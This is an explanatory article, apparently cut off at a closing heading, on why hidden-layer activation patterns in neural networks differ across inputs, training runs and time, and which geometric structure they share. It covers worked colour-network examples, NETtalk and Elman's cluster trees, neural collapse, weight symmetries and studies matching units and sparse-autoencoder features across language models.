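# Hidden-layer activation patterns: why they vary across inputs, individuals and time, and what structure is shared

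## Activation patterns, activation space and the question of shared structure

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Some units take in the input, others deliver the output, and those in between form hidden layers. Each input produces some level of activity in every unit of a hidden layer, and the list of those levels is the network's activation pattern for that input. The pattern differs for almost every input. It also differs between two networks that learned the same task separately, and it changes within one network during training. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked whether the grouping of these patterns and the relative distances between them stay the same even when the activity levels differ.

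### A small network and its training

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) trained small networks to name colours. The simplest version has twelve input units, which hold numbers between 0 and 1 for the intensity of light from a colour sample at twelve wavelengths across the visible spectrum. These units feed three hidden units, which feed five output units, one each for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The correct output for a red sample is full activity in the red unit and none in the other four.

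Every connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, this network has 12 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 51 of them. A hidden unit multiplies each input activity *s* by the weight *w* on its connection and adds up the results:

E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₂s₁₂

An S-shaped function, commonly 1/(1 + e^(−E)), where E is the total, then converts the total into an activity between 0 and 1. A total of −2 gives an activity of 0.12, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The output units repeat the calculation with the three hidden activities as their inputs. Many networks also give each unit a threshold, an adjustable number that shifts its total up or down.

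Training sets the weights, usually by backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* as a way to train networks with hidden units. The program runs a training example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adds up the squared differences to get an error. It then works out how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly, starting with the weights next to the output and going back layer by layer. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, then goes on to the next example. After many thousands of these steps, the network classifies most of its training examples correctly, and often new ones too. The right answers specify only what the output units should do, so the activity of the hidden units ends up as whatever helped to reduce the error.

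The starting weights have to be random. If all three hidden units began with identical weights, they would receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another. A program draws the starting weights, and usually the order of the training examples, from a random number generator, and a single number called the random seed determines the generator's output. Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds count here as two individuals, much as two people or two animals do. *PolyPythias* (2025) applies this idea to language models by adding 45 training runs to an existing family of models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes.

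### From activity levels to geometry

Suppose a trained colour network responds to five samples with the patterns in the second column below. The numbers are made up, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.

| Sample | Activation pattern | to red A | to red B | to purple | to blue A | to blue B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red A | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| red B | (0.8, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
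| purple | (0.5, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| blue A | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9) | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.17 |
| blue B | (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0 |

If each of three hidden units is given its own axis, every activation pattern is a point inside a cube, which is the network's activation space. A layer of 80 units has an activation space with 80 axes, which nobody can picture, but the same calculations apply. While the weights stay fixed, the same input produces the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* notes that a network in which activity flows only forward gives the same output every time it receives the same input.

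The remaining columns give the Euclidean (straight-line) distances between the points. The distance between two patterns is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between them at each unit. The two reds are 0.14 apart, and red A is 1.14 from blue A.

A cluster is a group of patterns that lie closer to each other than to the rest, as the two reds do here. Shea (2003) points out in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that closeness is relative to the spread of that particular network's points, and that a cluster may have vague edges. The prototype of a category is the average of all its patterns, so the prototype for red is (0.85, 0.25, 0.10), even if no actual sample produces that pattern.

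According to Shea, the distance between points in activation space matters because the next layer applies the same fixed weights to whatever it receives, so nearby points give later layers similar inputs. Suppose the output unit for red has weights of 4, −2 and −3 from the three hidden units. Red A then gives it a total of 2.9 and red B a total of 2.3, which the S-shaped function turns into activities of 0.95 and 0.91. Blue A gives it −2.9, or an activity of 0.05. Later layers can still separate nearby points if the weights are large enough.

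Now take a second network with the same three hidden units in a different order, so that red A produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) and the patterns for the other samples are reordered in the same way. None of the five patterns matches its counterpart in the first network, but all ten distances between patterns are the same. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole set of points would also preserve the distances, as would adding a fourth hidden unit with the same activity for every input. Relative geometry here means this set of distances (or similarities) among patterns, regardless of where the patterns lie or which units carry them. Real networks never differ this neatly, so they share relative geometry to varying degrees.

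### Cluster trees and what NETtalk's hidden layer contained

A table of distances is easy to read for five patterns but impractical for several hundred, so in the 1980s researchers turned to hierarchical cluster analysis, a statistical method that arranges the patterns in a tree. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) describes the procedure, which starts with each pattern as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters.

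In the colour example, the reds merge first, at a distance of 0.14, and then the blues, at 0.17. Further mergers require a rule for the distance between groups. Complete linkage uses the distance between the two members, one from each group, that are farthest apart. By this rule, purple is 0.51 from the blues and 0.64 from the reds, so it joins the blues. The reds join last, at 1.14. The tree is a drawing of these mergers, with each fork at the height of its distance. A horizontal cut at a height of 0.4 leaves three groups (reds, purple, blues), and a cut at 0.8 leaves two. Other rules use the two nearest members, or the average over all pairs, and can give somewhat different trees.

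The procedure returns a tree for any set of points, even random ones. A tree is therefore informative only if its branches match information that was not used to build it.

The best-known early tree of this kind came from NETtalk, a network that turned written English into speech sounds, described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987). NETtalk took in seven letters at a time through 203 input units and was trained to produce the sound of the middle letter, using the other six as context. It had 80 hidden units. Most of its 26 output units stood for features of how the mouth forms a sound, such as voicing or vowel height. Its 18,629 weights, including thresholds, all started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3.

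Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined the hidden layer after the network had learned to produce 95% of the sounds correctly in a list of the 1,000 most common words. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity, so examining units one at a time was of limited use. Instead, they computed the mean activity of every hidden unit for each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as *c* with "k". This gave 79 prototypes, each a point in an 80-dimensional space, which they grouped into a tree using complete-linkage clustering.

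The tree's first fork separates all the vowels from all the consonants. The vowels then divide by letter, so different sounds of the same letter tend to sit together, while the consonants group more by how similar they sound, with hard *c* beside *k*.

The output code may have contributed to this structure, because it described vowels and consonants largely by different mouth features, so the correct outputs for two vowels already resembled each other. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Rosenberg found the same main split in a version of NETtalk that had a separate output unit for each sound, which made any two correct outputs equally different. That tree, of 48 sounds, still divided into vowels and consonants, with two exceptions on the consonant side. Its lower branches were nearly the reverse of those in the other tree. Vowels divided by tongue position, first front against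 back and then high against low, and consonants mostly by the letter that typically spells them. This reversal may owe as much to the method as to the networks, because one analysis averaged over letter–sound pairs and the other over sounds. The split between vowels and consonants still looks much more robust than the lower branches. Rosenberg attributed much of the vowel arrangement to English spelling, because the letters that spell a vowel already carry information about where in the mouth a speaker forms it.

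Sejnowski and Rosenberg also repeated the clustering on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and the researchers could not find units in different networks that did the same job. Yet all three trees showed the same hierarchy, apart from some details. The result is suggestive but limited, since it covers three networks of one design and the trees were compared by eye. Laakso and Cottrell later objected that this kind of comparison doesn't measure how similar two trees are, and proposed correlating the two networks' lists of pairwise distances instead.

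### Language models, and the question

Modern language models can be described in the same way, but they have far more units. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a stack of layers. *Less is More* (2025) describes each token in its context as having one vector at each layer, usually called a hidden state, and treats the vectors from a collection of text as a cloud of points with Euclidean distances between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) examines Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters and 2,304 units per layer. The analysis reads the units' activity after each of 26 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 260 activation patterns. To get a point for Texas, for example, one enters a short phrase ending in "Texas" and keeps the pattern at the last token.

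These models differ from NETtalk in two ways. Their activity values are not confined to the range from 0 to 1, and a token's pattern depends on the text around it, so one word has many patterns. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how successive layers refine these patterns.

Activation patterns vary across inputs, individuals and time. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard language models two different texts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, and they found no two alike in about five billion comparisons. Patterns vary across individuals because networks of the same design usually end up with quite different weights, depending, as Shea notes, on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.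 Patterns also change over time as training changes the weights, and they can change after training too. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) shows that a model can represent a piece of information as factual early in a conversation and as non-factual by the end.

Even if no single pattern recurs, the arrangement of the patterns may still be shared. The philosopher Paul Churchland needed this to be true because he held that nearness in activation space is likeness of meaning. Networks can also share a grouping without sharing a relative geometry. For example, two colour networks could agree on every cluster, keeping reds with reds and blues with blues, while one placed purple next to blue and the other placed it next to red.

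## Variation across inputs: why each input has its own pattern and how patterns form clusters

A unit's activity can take any value in a continuous range, so two different inputs rarely produce the same pattern. In the colour network, a hidden unit responds identically to two samples only if the differences between their twelve input values, each multiplied by the unit's weight for that input, add up to zero. For the whole pattern to match, this must be true of all three hidden units. Such pairs exist because three sums cannot capture every possible difference across twelve numbers, much as two mixtures of light with different spectra can look the same to an eye with three types of colour receptor. But two samples picked without regard to the weights would almost never match in this way.

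The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues for language models rests on a similar idea. They treat the squared distance between two texts' last-token patterns as a function of the model's weights. A function built from smooth operations of the kind these models use is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some setting of the weights always gives the two texts different patterns, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and no finite number of training steps moves them onto it. The guarantee does not cover units whose response has a sharp corner, such as those that use the common ReLU function. ReLU passes on positive totals and turns negative totals into zero, so any two inputs that leave a unit's total below zero give it the same activity.

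The patterns also retain the input text. Nikolaou and colleagues used the patterns at every position in a single layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to reconstruct 100 test texts of 20 tokens each without error.

Distinct patterns can still be very close. Across 100,000 texts, the two closest patterns in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart. Training largely determines which patterns are close together.

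### How training pulls patterns together

Inputs that need the same answer must produce nearly the same output, which is usually easiest if their hidden patterns are similar. In the colour network, the red output unit has weights of 4, −2 and −3, so the error for a red sample falls if the hidden pattern moves in the direction (4, −2, −3), with more activity in the first unit and less in the other two. For any other sample, the error falls if the pattern moves the opposite way. Training moves the patterns indirectly, by correcting the weights that produce them.

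The push on a red sample is proportional to (1 − a) × a(1 − a), where a is the activity of the red output unit and a(1 − a) is the slope of the S-shaped function. This product is about 0.0024 for red A, whose activity is 0.95, and about 0.0074 for red B, whose activity is 0.91. The push on red B is three times as strong, so red B tends to catch up.

This process leaves some differences between patterns in place. If the first hidden activity rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, the red unit's total stays the same, since 4 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0. The red unit's error therefore does not remove such a difference. The other output units' errors might, but when a layer has many more units than the next layer needs, many harmless differences can remain.

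In a deep network, these corrections reach every layer, and each layer can bring inputs of the same class a little closer together. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on four collections of images. The ratio of the scatter within classes to the spread between classes fell with depth and, at every layer, with further training. In the last hidden layer, it fell from 1.25 to 0.004 for handwritten digits and from 21.3 to 0.034 for small photographs of ten kinds of object. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a law for simplified networks whose units only add up their inputs. In these networks, the ratio shrinks by a constant factor per layer, and the total shrinkage depends mainly on the number of layers relative to their width.

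### Elman's word clusters

Classes can also form without class labels. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 sentences, each two or three words long, such as "woman smash plate". After each word, the program copied the activities of the network's 150 hidden units into 150 context units, which fed back into the hidden layer along with the next word, a design called a simple recurrent network. The hidden pattern for a word therefore depended on the words before it.

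Each of the 29 words had its own input unit and its own output unit, so any two words were equally different. Unlike NETtalk's output code, this code could not contribute to the grouping, so word order was the only information about word classes. The network could not predict exactly which word would come next, but its outputs came close to the actual probabilities, with an average cosine of 0.916 between the two (1 would be a perfect match in proportions).

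After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through the network once more, and saved about 27,000 hidden patterns. Elman then averaged the patterns for each word to get 29 prototypes and arranged them in a tree. The main fork separates verbs from nouns. Verbs divide by whether they take a direct object, and nouns divide into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split again into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones include groups of breakable and edible things.

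Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the averaging could have created these groups. Hidden patterns depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words. The average patterns for those words would therefore resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing. Plate suggested clustering the individual occurrences as a check, and Elman did so. No occurrence of any word fell in a branch belonging to another word, and no two occurrences had identical patterns.

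This shows that the word clusters are real, but it is weaker evidence that training produced the larger groups that contain them. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one reading the same sentences would test that more directly. Context also strongly influenced the patterns. Elman replaced "man" throughout with "zog", a word the network had never received, and did no further training. The average pattern for "zog" took the same position relative to the other words as the one for "man" had.

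Shea treats clusters of this kind, rather than the single patterns in them, as the carriers of content.

### The same grouping in language models

In current language models, the patterns for different occurrences of a word also cluster together, at least until the late layers. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, collected Wikipedia passages that each ended in a chosen noun, with at least three full sentences before it. They recorded the pattern at that noun in every layer of Qwen3-8B and checked how many of its nearest neighbours were occurrences of the same noun. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of them were. By the final layers, the share had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the sets with the largest number of different nouns, still about a thousand times the share expected by chance. It may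 fall because the last layers have to predict the next word, and different nouns can lead to similar continuations.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much each influence contributes. They chose words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and split the average pattern M for word i in class c into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

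Here μ is the overall average, α is what the word adds in both classes, β is what the class adds to every word, and γ is what remains for each combination of word and class. In six small models, the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation among individual occurrences, the class for 1% to 3%, and the combination for 2% to 8%. The remaining 56% to 72% came from the context.

The tiny share for class is consistent with Elman's tree, where the split between nouns and verbs was the largest. Each of Elman's words belonged to only one class, so a word's own average already included the effect of its class. Houghton and colleagues separated the effect of class from that of the word by using only words that occur as both nouns and verbs. They also found that the contribution of class grows from layer to layer, as expected if the model works out the class from context.

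*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the patterns for animate and inanimate verbs are already clearly separate when they enter the first layer, before the model has taken any other word into account. In Elman's network, by contrast, a word's pattern depended heavily on the words before it.

### Neural collapse

In image classifiers, this pull can become extreme. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three designs on seven collections of images, and continued training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The error measure can still fall at that stage because the outputs can become more confident. During this phase, activations in the last hidden layer approached a simple arrangement, which Papyan and colleagues called neural collapse.

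Let h be the pattern for a training image, p the prototype of its class, and g the average over all images, with the same number of images in each of C classes. First, the scatter within classes shrinks towards zero:

average of (h − p)(h − p)ᵀ → 0

The expression on the left is a table with a row and a column for every unit. The diagonal entries give each unit's variance within classes, and the other entries show how pairs of units vary together. If the whole table is zero, every image's pattern is exactly its class's prototype.

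Second, the centred prototypes, p − g, become equally long and spread out at equal angles. If q is the prototype of any other class, then

cos(p − g, q − g) → −1/(C − 1)

For five classes, the cosine is −0.25, an angle of about 104.5°. The five centred prototypes, scaled to length 1, add up to zero because centring subtracts their average, g. The dot product of their sum with itself is therefore also zero. Expanding it gives five products of a prototype with itself, each equal to 1, and 20 products of two different prototypes, each equal to the cosine, so 5 + 20 × cos = 0. The distance between any two of the scaled prototypes is √(2 + 2 × 0.25), or about 1.58.

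The output weights also line up with the prototypes, so the network ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest one.

If a network with a wide hidden layer collapsed completely on the five colour names, purple would be the same distance, 1.58, from blue as from yellow. You could tell from the patterns exactly which samples belong together, but not which colours are alike. Two such networks would have the same relative geometry, even if one were trained on five breeds of dog instead, because the distances depend only on the number of classes. The network with three hidden units could not reach this arrangement, because at most four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions, so some of its colours have to stay closer than others.

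Collapse is a limit that training approaches, so it is compatible with every input having its own pattern.

### Where collapse is partial or absent

Similarity between classes can appear early in training and fade later. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small language models on an artificial language with eight answers, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. Nothing in the training signal marked "red circle" as closer to "red square" than to "blue star". Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or shape still had more similar last-layer patterns. With enough training, the larger models' patterns for different answers moved towards being equally far apart, and most of this similarity faded. It could remain visible in earlier layers, because collapse is generally strongest near the output.

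Papyan and colleagues used classes of equal size. Zhao and colleagues cite theoretical work on classes of unequal size, in which the similarity between prototypes depends on how frequent the classes are. The distances between prototypes are then no longer equal, but they still don't reflect the content of the inputs.

Next-token prediction is further from the simple case because every token in the vocabulary is a class, some tokens are vastly more common than others, and one context can have several correct continuations. "San Francisco is famous for its", for example, can be followed by "skyscrapers" or "restaurants". According to Zhao and colleagues, contexts that share continuations get similar patterns, which preserves similarities in meaning. But a long context hardly ever occurs twice in the training data, so most contexts have only one recorded continuation, which in theory should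 favour collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured hundreds of language models and found that signs of collapse increase with model size and training. It also describes such models as undertrained, so training probably stops long before collapse is complete.

Collapse on the training data need not extend to new data either. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a standard image network's patterns do not collapse for test images, and that in several settings more collapse on training images goes with worse results on test images or new tasks. A new task may well require distinctions that collapse has removed. Papyan and colleagues had linked collapse to better performance, but test accuracy typically rose by only about a third of a percentage point during the late phase, and it fell for two of their three networks on ImageNet,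 the largest collection.

### Information inside a cluster

If collapse is incomplete, inputs that share a category can still differ in where their patterns lie within the cluster. In Elman's 1990 network, the patterns for "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, and the cluster for "girl" had the same internal layout. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had found something similar with strings of symbols from a small artificial grammar. The hidden patterns contained information about the entire path through the grammar, not only about the current symbol.

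Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, then used sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", a network has to retain the information that "boys" is plural while it processes "Mary chases". Elman used principal component analysis to find the directions in activation space along which the 70-unit patterns varied most. The patterns for sentences that began with "boy" and "boys" stayed apart along one direction until the main verb arrived, and then converged. Subject nouns and object nouns had different positions along other directions. The patterns for the words of a relative clause followed roughly the same path as those for the main clause, but were shifted to one side, and each additional level of nesting shifted them further. After about three levels, the positions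 became too imprecise to distinguish.

The network also produced different activation patterns for successive relative clauses where the prediction task did not require it. This is consistent with training removing only differences that affect the error.

Large models show comparable structure. After removing the word's own contribution and the direction shared by all nouns and verbs, Houghton and colleagues could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with up to 94% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. *Light or Full Verb?* (2026) holds the verb and sentence frame fixed and compares objects that give the verb its full meaning, as in "give a book", with objects that leave it very little, as in "give a speech". The patterns for the two kinds of object separate in most models and layers, though differences in meaning between the nouns themselves could account for some of the separation.

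It is less clear how much useful information survives when a cluster has almost collapsed. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split each class at random into halves and compared how the units' activities correlated in each half. Before training, the difference between two halves of a class was only 0.01 to 0.11 times the difference between two classes. By the end of training, it was 0.26 to 0.72 times as large. The remaining scatter had become much less characteristic of its class, and was perhaps mostly noise. The comparison is complicated because between a quarter and a half of the last-layer units had fallen silent for a typical class, but the ratio still rose after a correction for these units.

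### Continuous variables

How patterns cluster also depends partly on the scale at which they are examined. Osman and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of noun patterns, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby points vary. With a small neighbourhood, the estimate reflected how one noun varies across contexts, which it does in many directions. As the neighbourhood grew, the estimate came to reflect the whole range of nouns. This change began where the number of neighbours reached the number of occurrences per noun. If that number is 128, a set of 10,000 patterns contains about 78 different nouns.

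*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the idea of collapse to tasks without classes, where networks output continuous quantities. Differences in activity that relate to the target count as signal, and all others count as noise. In a collapsed layer, little noise remains, and a weighted sum of the activities is enough to recover the target.

The shape of the patterns therefore depends on what the network estimates. If it estimates only the brightness of a colour sample, complete collapse puts its patterns along a line from dark to bright. If it estimates brightness and saturation, they fill part of a flat surface. If its two outputs are the coordinates of a hue on the colour circle, they form a closed curve. Cluster analysis would still return a tree in each case, but it would split the patterns wherever the sample happened to have gaps. The information is in the distances between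 patterns, since purple stays between blue and red on the closed curve, whereas complete collapse in a network that classifies colours under five names would put purple equally far from the other four.

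## Variation across individuals: why networks trained on the same task use different patterns

Two networks trained to name colours can give every sample the same name but have different activation patterns, because training specifies only the outputs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) list what may differ between two networks: the random seed, the size and architecture, the amount, order and content of the data, and the details of training. They treat a change of seed as the smallest of these differences, but it still changes most of what single units do.

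### Sources of variation

Before training, one of the three hidden units in a colour network might by chance respond slightly more to long wavelengths than the other two. Training can strengthen this tendency until that unit is the most active of the three for red. With other starting weights, a different unit may take this role, or two units may share it.

The order of the examples matters because each correction depends on the weights produced by earlier corrections. If most of the first hundred samples are red, the network moves to different weights than if most are blue, and all later training continues from there.

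These two influences are hard to separate without networks that share one and differ in the other. PolyPythias was supposed to include language models that differ only in their starting weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, discovered that the released models did not have different starting seeds, and retrained two of them. This casts doubt on earlier comparisons that relied on the released models to isolate the effect of starting weights.

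Wider networks have more ways to produce the same outputs with different patterns. For example, replacing a hidden unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves the outputs unchanged but alters the distances between patterns, because differences in that unit's activity count twice. In theory, two networks with infinitely wide layers would differ only in the order of their units, because the randomness averages out. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested for a trend in this direction by making an image network up to 32 times wider. The correlation between two networks' units, after the best possible reordering, hardly changed. At all but the narrowest widths, it was lower for two trained networks than for two untrained ones, so training had made the units less alike.

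Networks with different architectures may have different numbers of layers and units, in which case their units can't all be matched one to one. At least in language models, a difference in architecture seems to weaken the match between single units only slightly more than a difference in random seed does. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, paired each unit in one model with its most correlated unit in another and tested the pairs on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 over twelve pairs of models, most of them from different families, and was 0.30 for two models that differed only in seed.

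The input encoding determines what the first layer of weights multiplies. A network that receives light intensities at twelve wavelengths and one that receives the responses of three colour receptors cannot have matching input weights, but their hidden patterns may still be arranged similarly. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on several encodings of the same colours to test this. In language models, the encoding depends on how the model splits text into tokens, so two models that split a sentence differently may produce different numbers of patterns for it.

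Finally, the training data determine which distinctions reduce the error. A colour network trained mostly on greens reduces its error more by separating yellowish greens from yellow than by separating purple from blue, so its hidden patterns will probably reflect the first distinction more strongly.

### Different patterns, identical outputs

Some differences between networks do not affect their behaviour. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter space symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input.

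The simplest symmetry is a swap of two hidden units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer adds up the same weighted activities in a different order, so its totals stay the same. Three units have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so red A could have any of these patterns:

(0.9, 0.2, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1, 0.9), (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), (0.1, 0.2, 0.9)

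A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways, or about 7 × 10¹¹⁸ for NETtalk's 80 hidden units. Reordering the units does not change the distances between activation patterns, as with the colour network earlier.

S-shaped units allow another change. If all of a unit's incoming weights and its threshold change sign, its activity goes from a to 1 − a. Reversing the signs of its outgoing weights and adjusting the next layer's thresholds then keeps the network's outputs the same. This change also preserves distances between patterns. For example, activities of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.1 and 0.5, which are still 0.4 apart. The three units in the colour network can be ordered in 6 ways, and each can be reversed or not, so 6 × 8 = 48 versions of the network have the same outputs.

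ReLU units can be rescaled, and this does alter distances. Let w be a unit's incoming weights, b its threshold and a its outgoing weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the change as

(w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), for any α > 0

The unit's activity becomes α times as large, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. Suppose the colour patterns came from ReLU units, and take α = 5 for the second unit. Purple changes from (0.5, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.5, 1.0, 0.6). Its distance from red A stays at 0.64, but its distance from blue A rises from 0.51 to 0.71. Purple was closer to blue A and is now closer to red A, although the network still gives the same answers.

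If no S-shaped function or ReLU separates two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, the freedom is greater still. For any invertible matrix M,

(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Brown and colleagues point out that if a matrix M transforms the hidden patterns and the next layer undoes the transformation, a single hidden unit could stand for anything. A rotation preserves the distances between patterns, but stretching the space in one direction changes them.

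| Change to the hidden layer | Where it leaves outputs the same | Distances between patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping units | Any layer whose units all use the same function | Unchanged |
| Reversing a unit | S-shaped units, with thresholds in the next layer | Unchanged |
| Rescaling a unit | ReLU units | Usually change |
| Rotating or mirroring the space | Between linear layers | Unchanged |
| Stretching or skewing the space | Between linear layers | Usually change |

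Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in their relative geometry, including which samples are close together. Extreme rescaling is unlikely in practice because many training methods penalise large weights, which favours a balance between incoming and outgoing weights.

### Matching units one by one

If two trained networks differed only by swaps, reordering the units in one would make them identical. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Convergent Learning* on four image networks with different starting weights and nearly equal accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). They correlated each unit's activity over a large set of images with that of every unit in the same layer of another network, and then paired the units.

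In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The average match was highest in this layer and lowest in the fourth. Requiring each unit to have its own partner made some pairs much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, leaving the sixth without a counterpart. They concluded that networks share some low-dimensional subspaces but use different axes within them.

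A stricter test gave a much less encouraging result. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared groups of units rather than individual ones. Let z be the list of one unit's activities over all test inputs. Two groups X and Y match if every unit in X satisfies

distance from z to the nearest weighted sum of Y's lists ≤ ε × length of z

and every unit in Y satisfies the same condition with respect to X. The number ε sets how much error the test allows. Their algorithm starts with both complete layers and removes any unit that fails, until all the remaining units pass. The share that remains is the similarity score.

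In most layers of the image networks tested, this share was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. The share was sometimes higher in layers near the input or output, but even there almost no single units or small groups of units matched.

Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks really were so different or the measure was unsuitable. The measure is demanding because a unit fails to match if it combines a shared response with enough activity found only in its own network. Removing that unit can make other units fail too, if their matches depended on it as part of a weighted sum. Two networks that score near zero may therefore still have similar distances between their patterns, which later measures such as CKA compare directly.

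In language models, only a few neurons recur across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens to compare neuron activations in five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. Among so many neurons, some would correlate by chance, so they also rotated each layer at random and subtracted the best correlations they found. They counted a neuron as recurring if the difference exceeded 0.5. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this criterion. The share was similar in a Pythia model and about 4% in the smaller GPT-2.

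The recurring neurons tend to activate rarely and have clear triggers, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they appear early in training and that over 80% still meet the criterion at later stages. Although only a small share of neurons recur, removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

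### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many units respond to several unrelated things, which may be why so few have a counterpart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to break activation patterns down into more meaningful parts, called features. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, it has an encoder that converts a pattern into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder that reconstructs the pattern from them:

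pattern ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in activation space, and each z is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. If two features always occur together, this method cannot reliably separate them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds, using the same layer of the same language model and the same data in the same order. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000, shared 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer,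 about 35% of features appeared in only one.

Some of the features that only one autoencoder found were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. These features cannot all be noise, so a single autoencoder probably misses some that another would find.

Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of features recur in GPT-2. According to Paulo and Belrose, those studies used smaller autoencoders with ReLU units and a penalty on activity, whereas theirs mostly kept a fixed number of the strongest features. In their own tests, ReLU autoencoders also shared more features across seeds, larger autoencoders shared fewer, and longer training increased the overlap. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, but neither gives a general figure for how many features recur. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*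 (2026), functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features will recur.

All this variation arises within one language model, so it comes from the autoencoders and not from differences between models. If two autoencoders of the same layer share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between two models is no evidence that the models differ. High overlap can also mislead. Another research group had found good matches between features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2, but Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that the autoencoders had all started from the same seed.

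Two sets of features can also divide the same space in different ways. This would fit Li and colleagues' conclusion about subspaces and axes in image networks. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an autoencoder's features as one useful way to divide activation space, not as the list of features the model really uses.

### Evidence that the axes are not arbitrary

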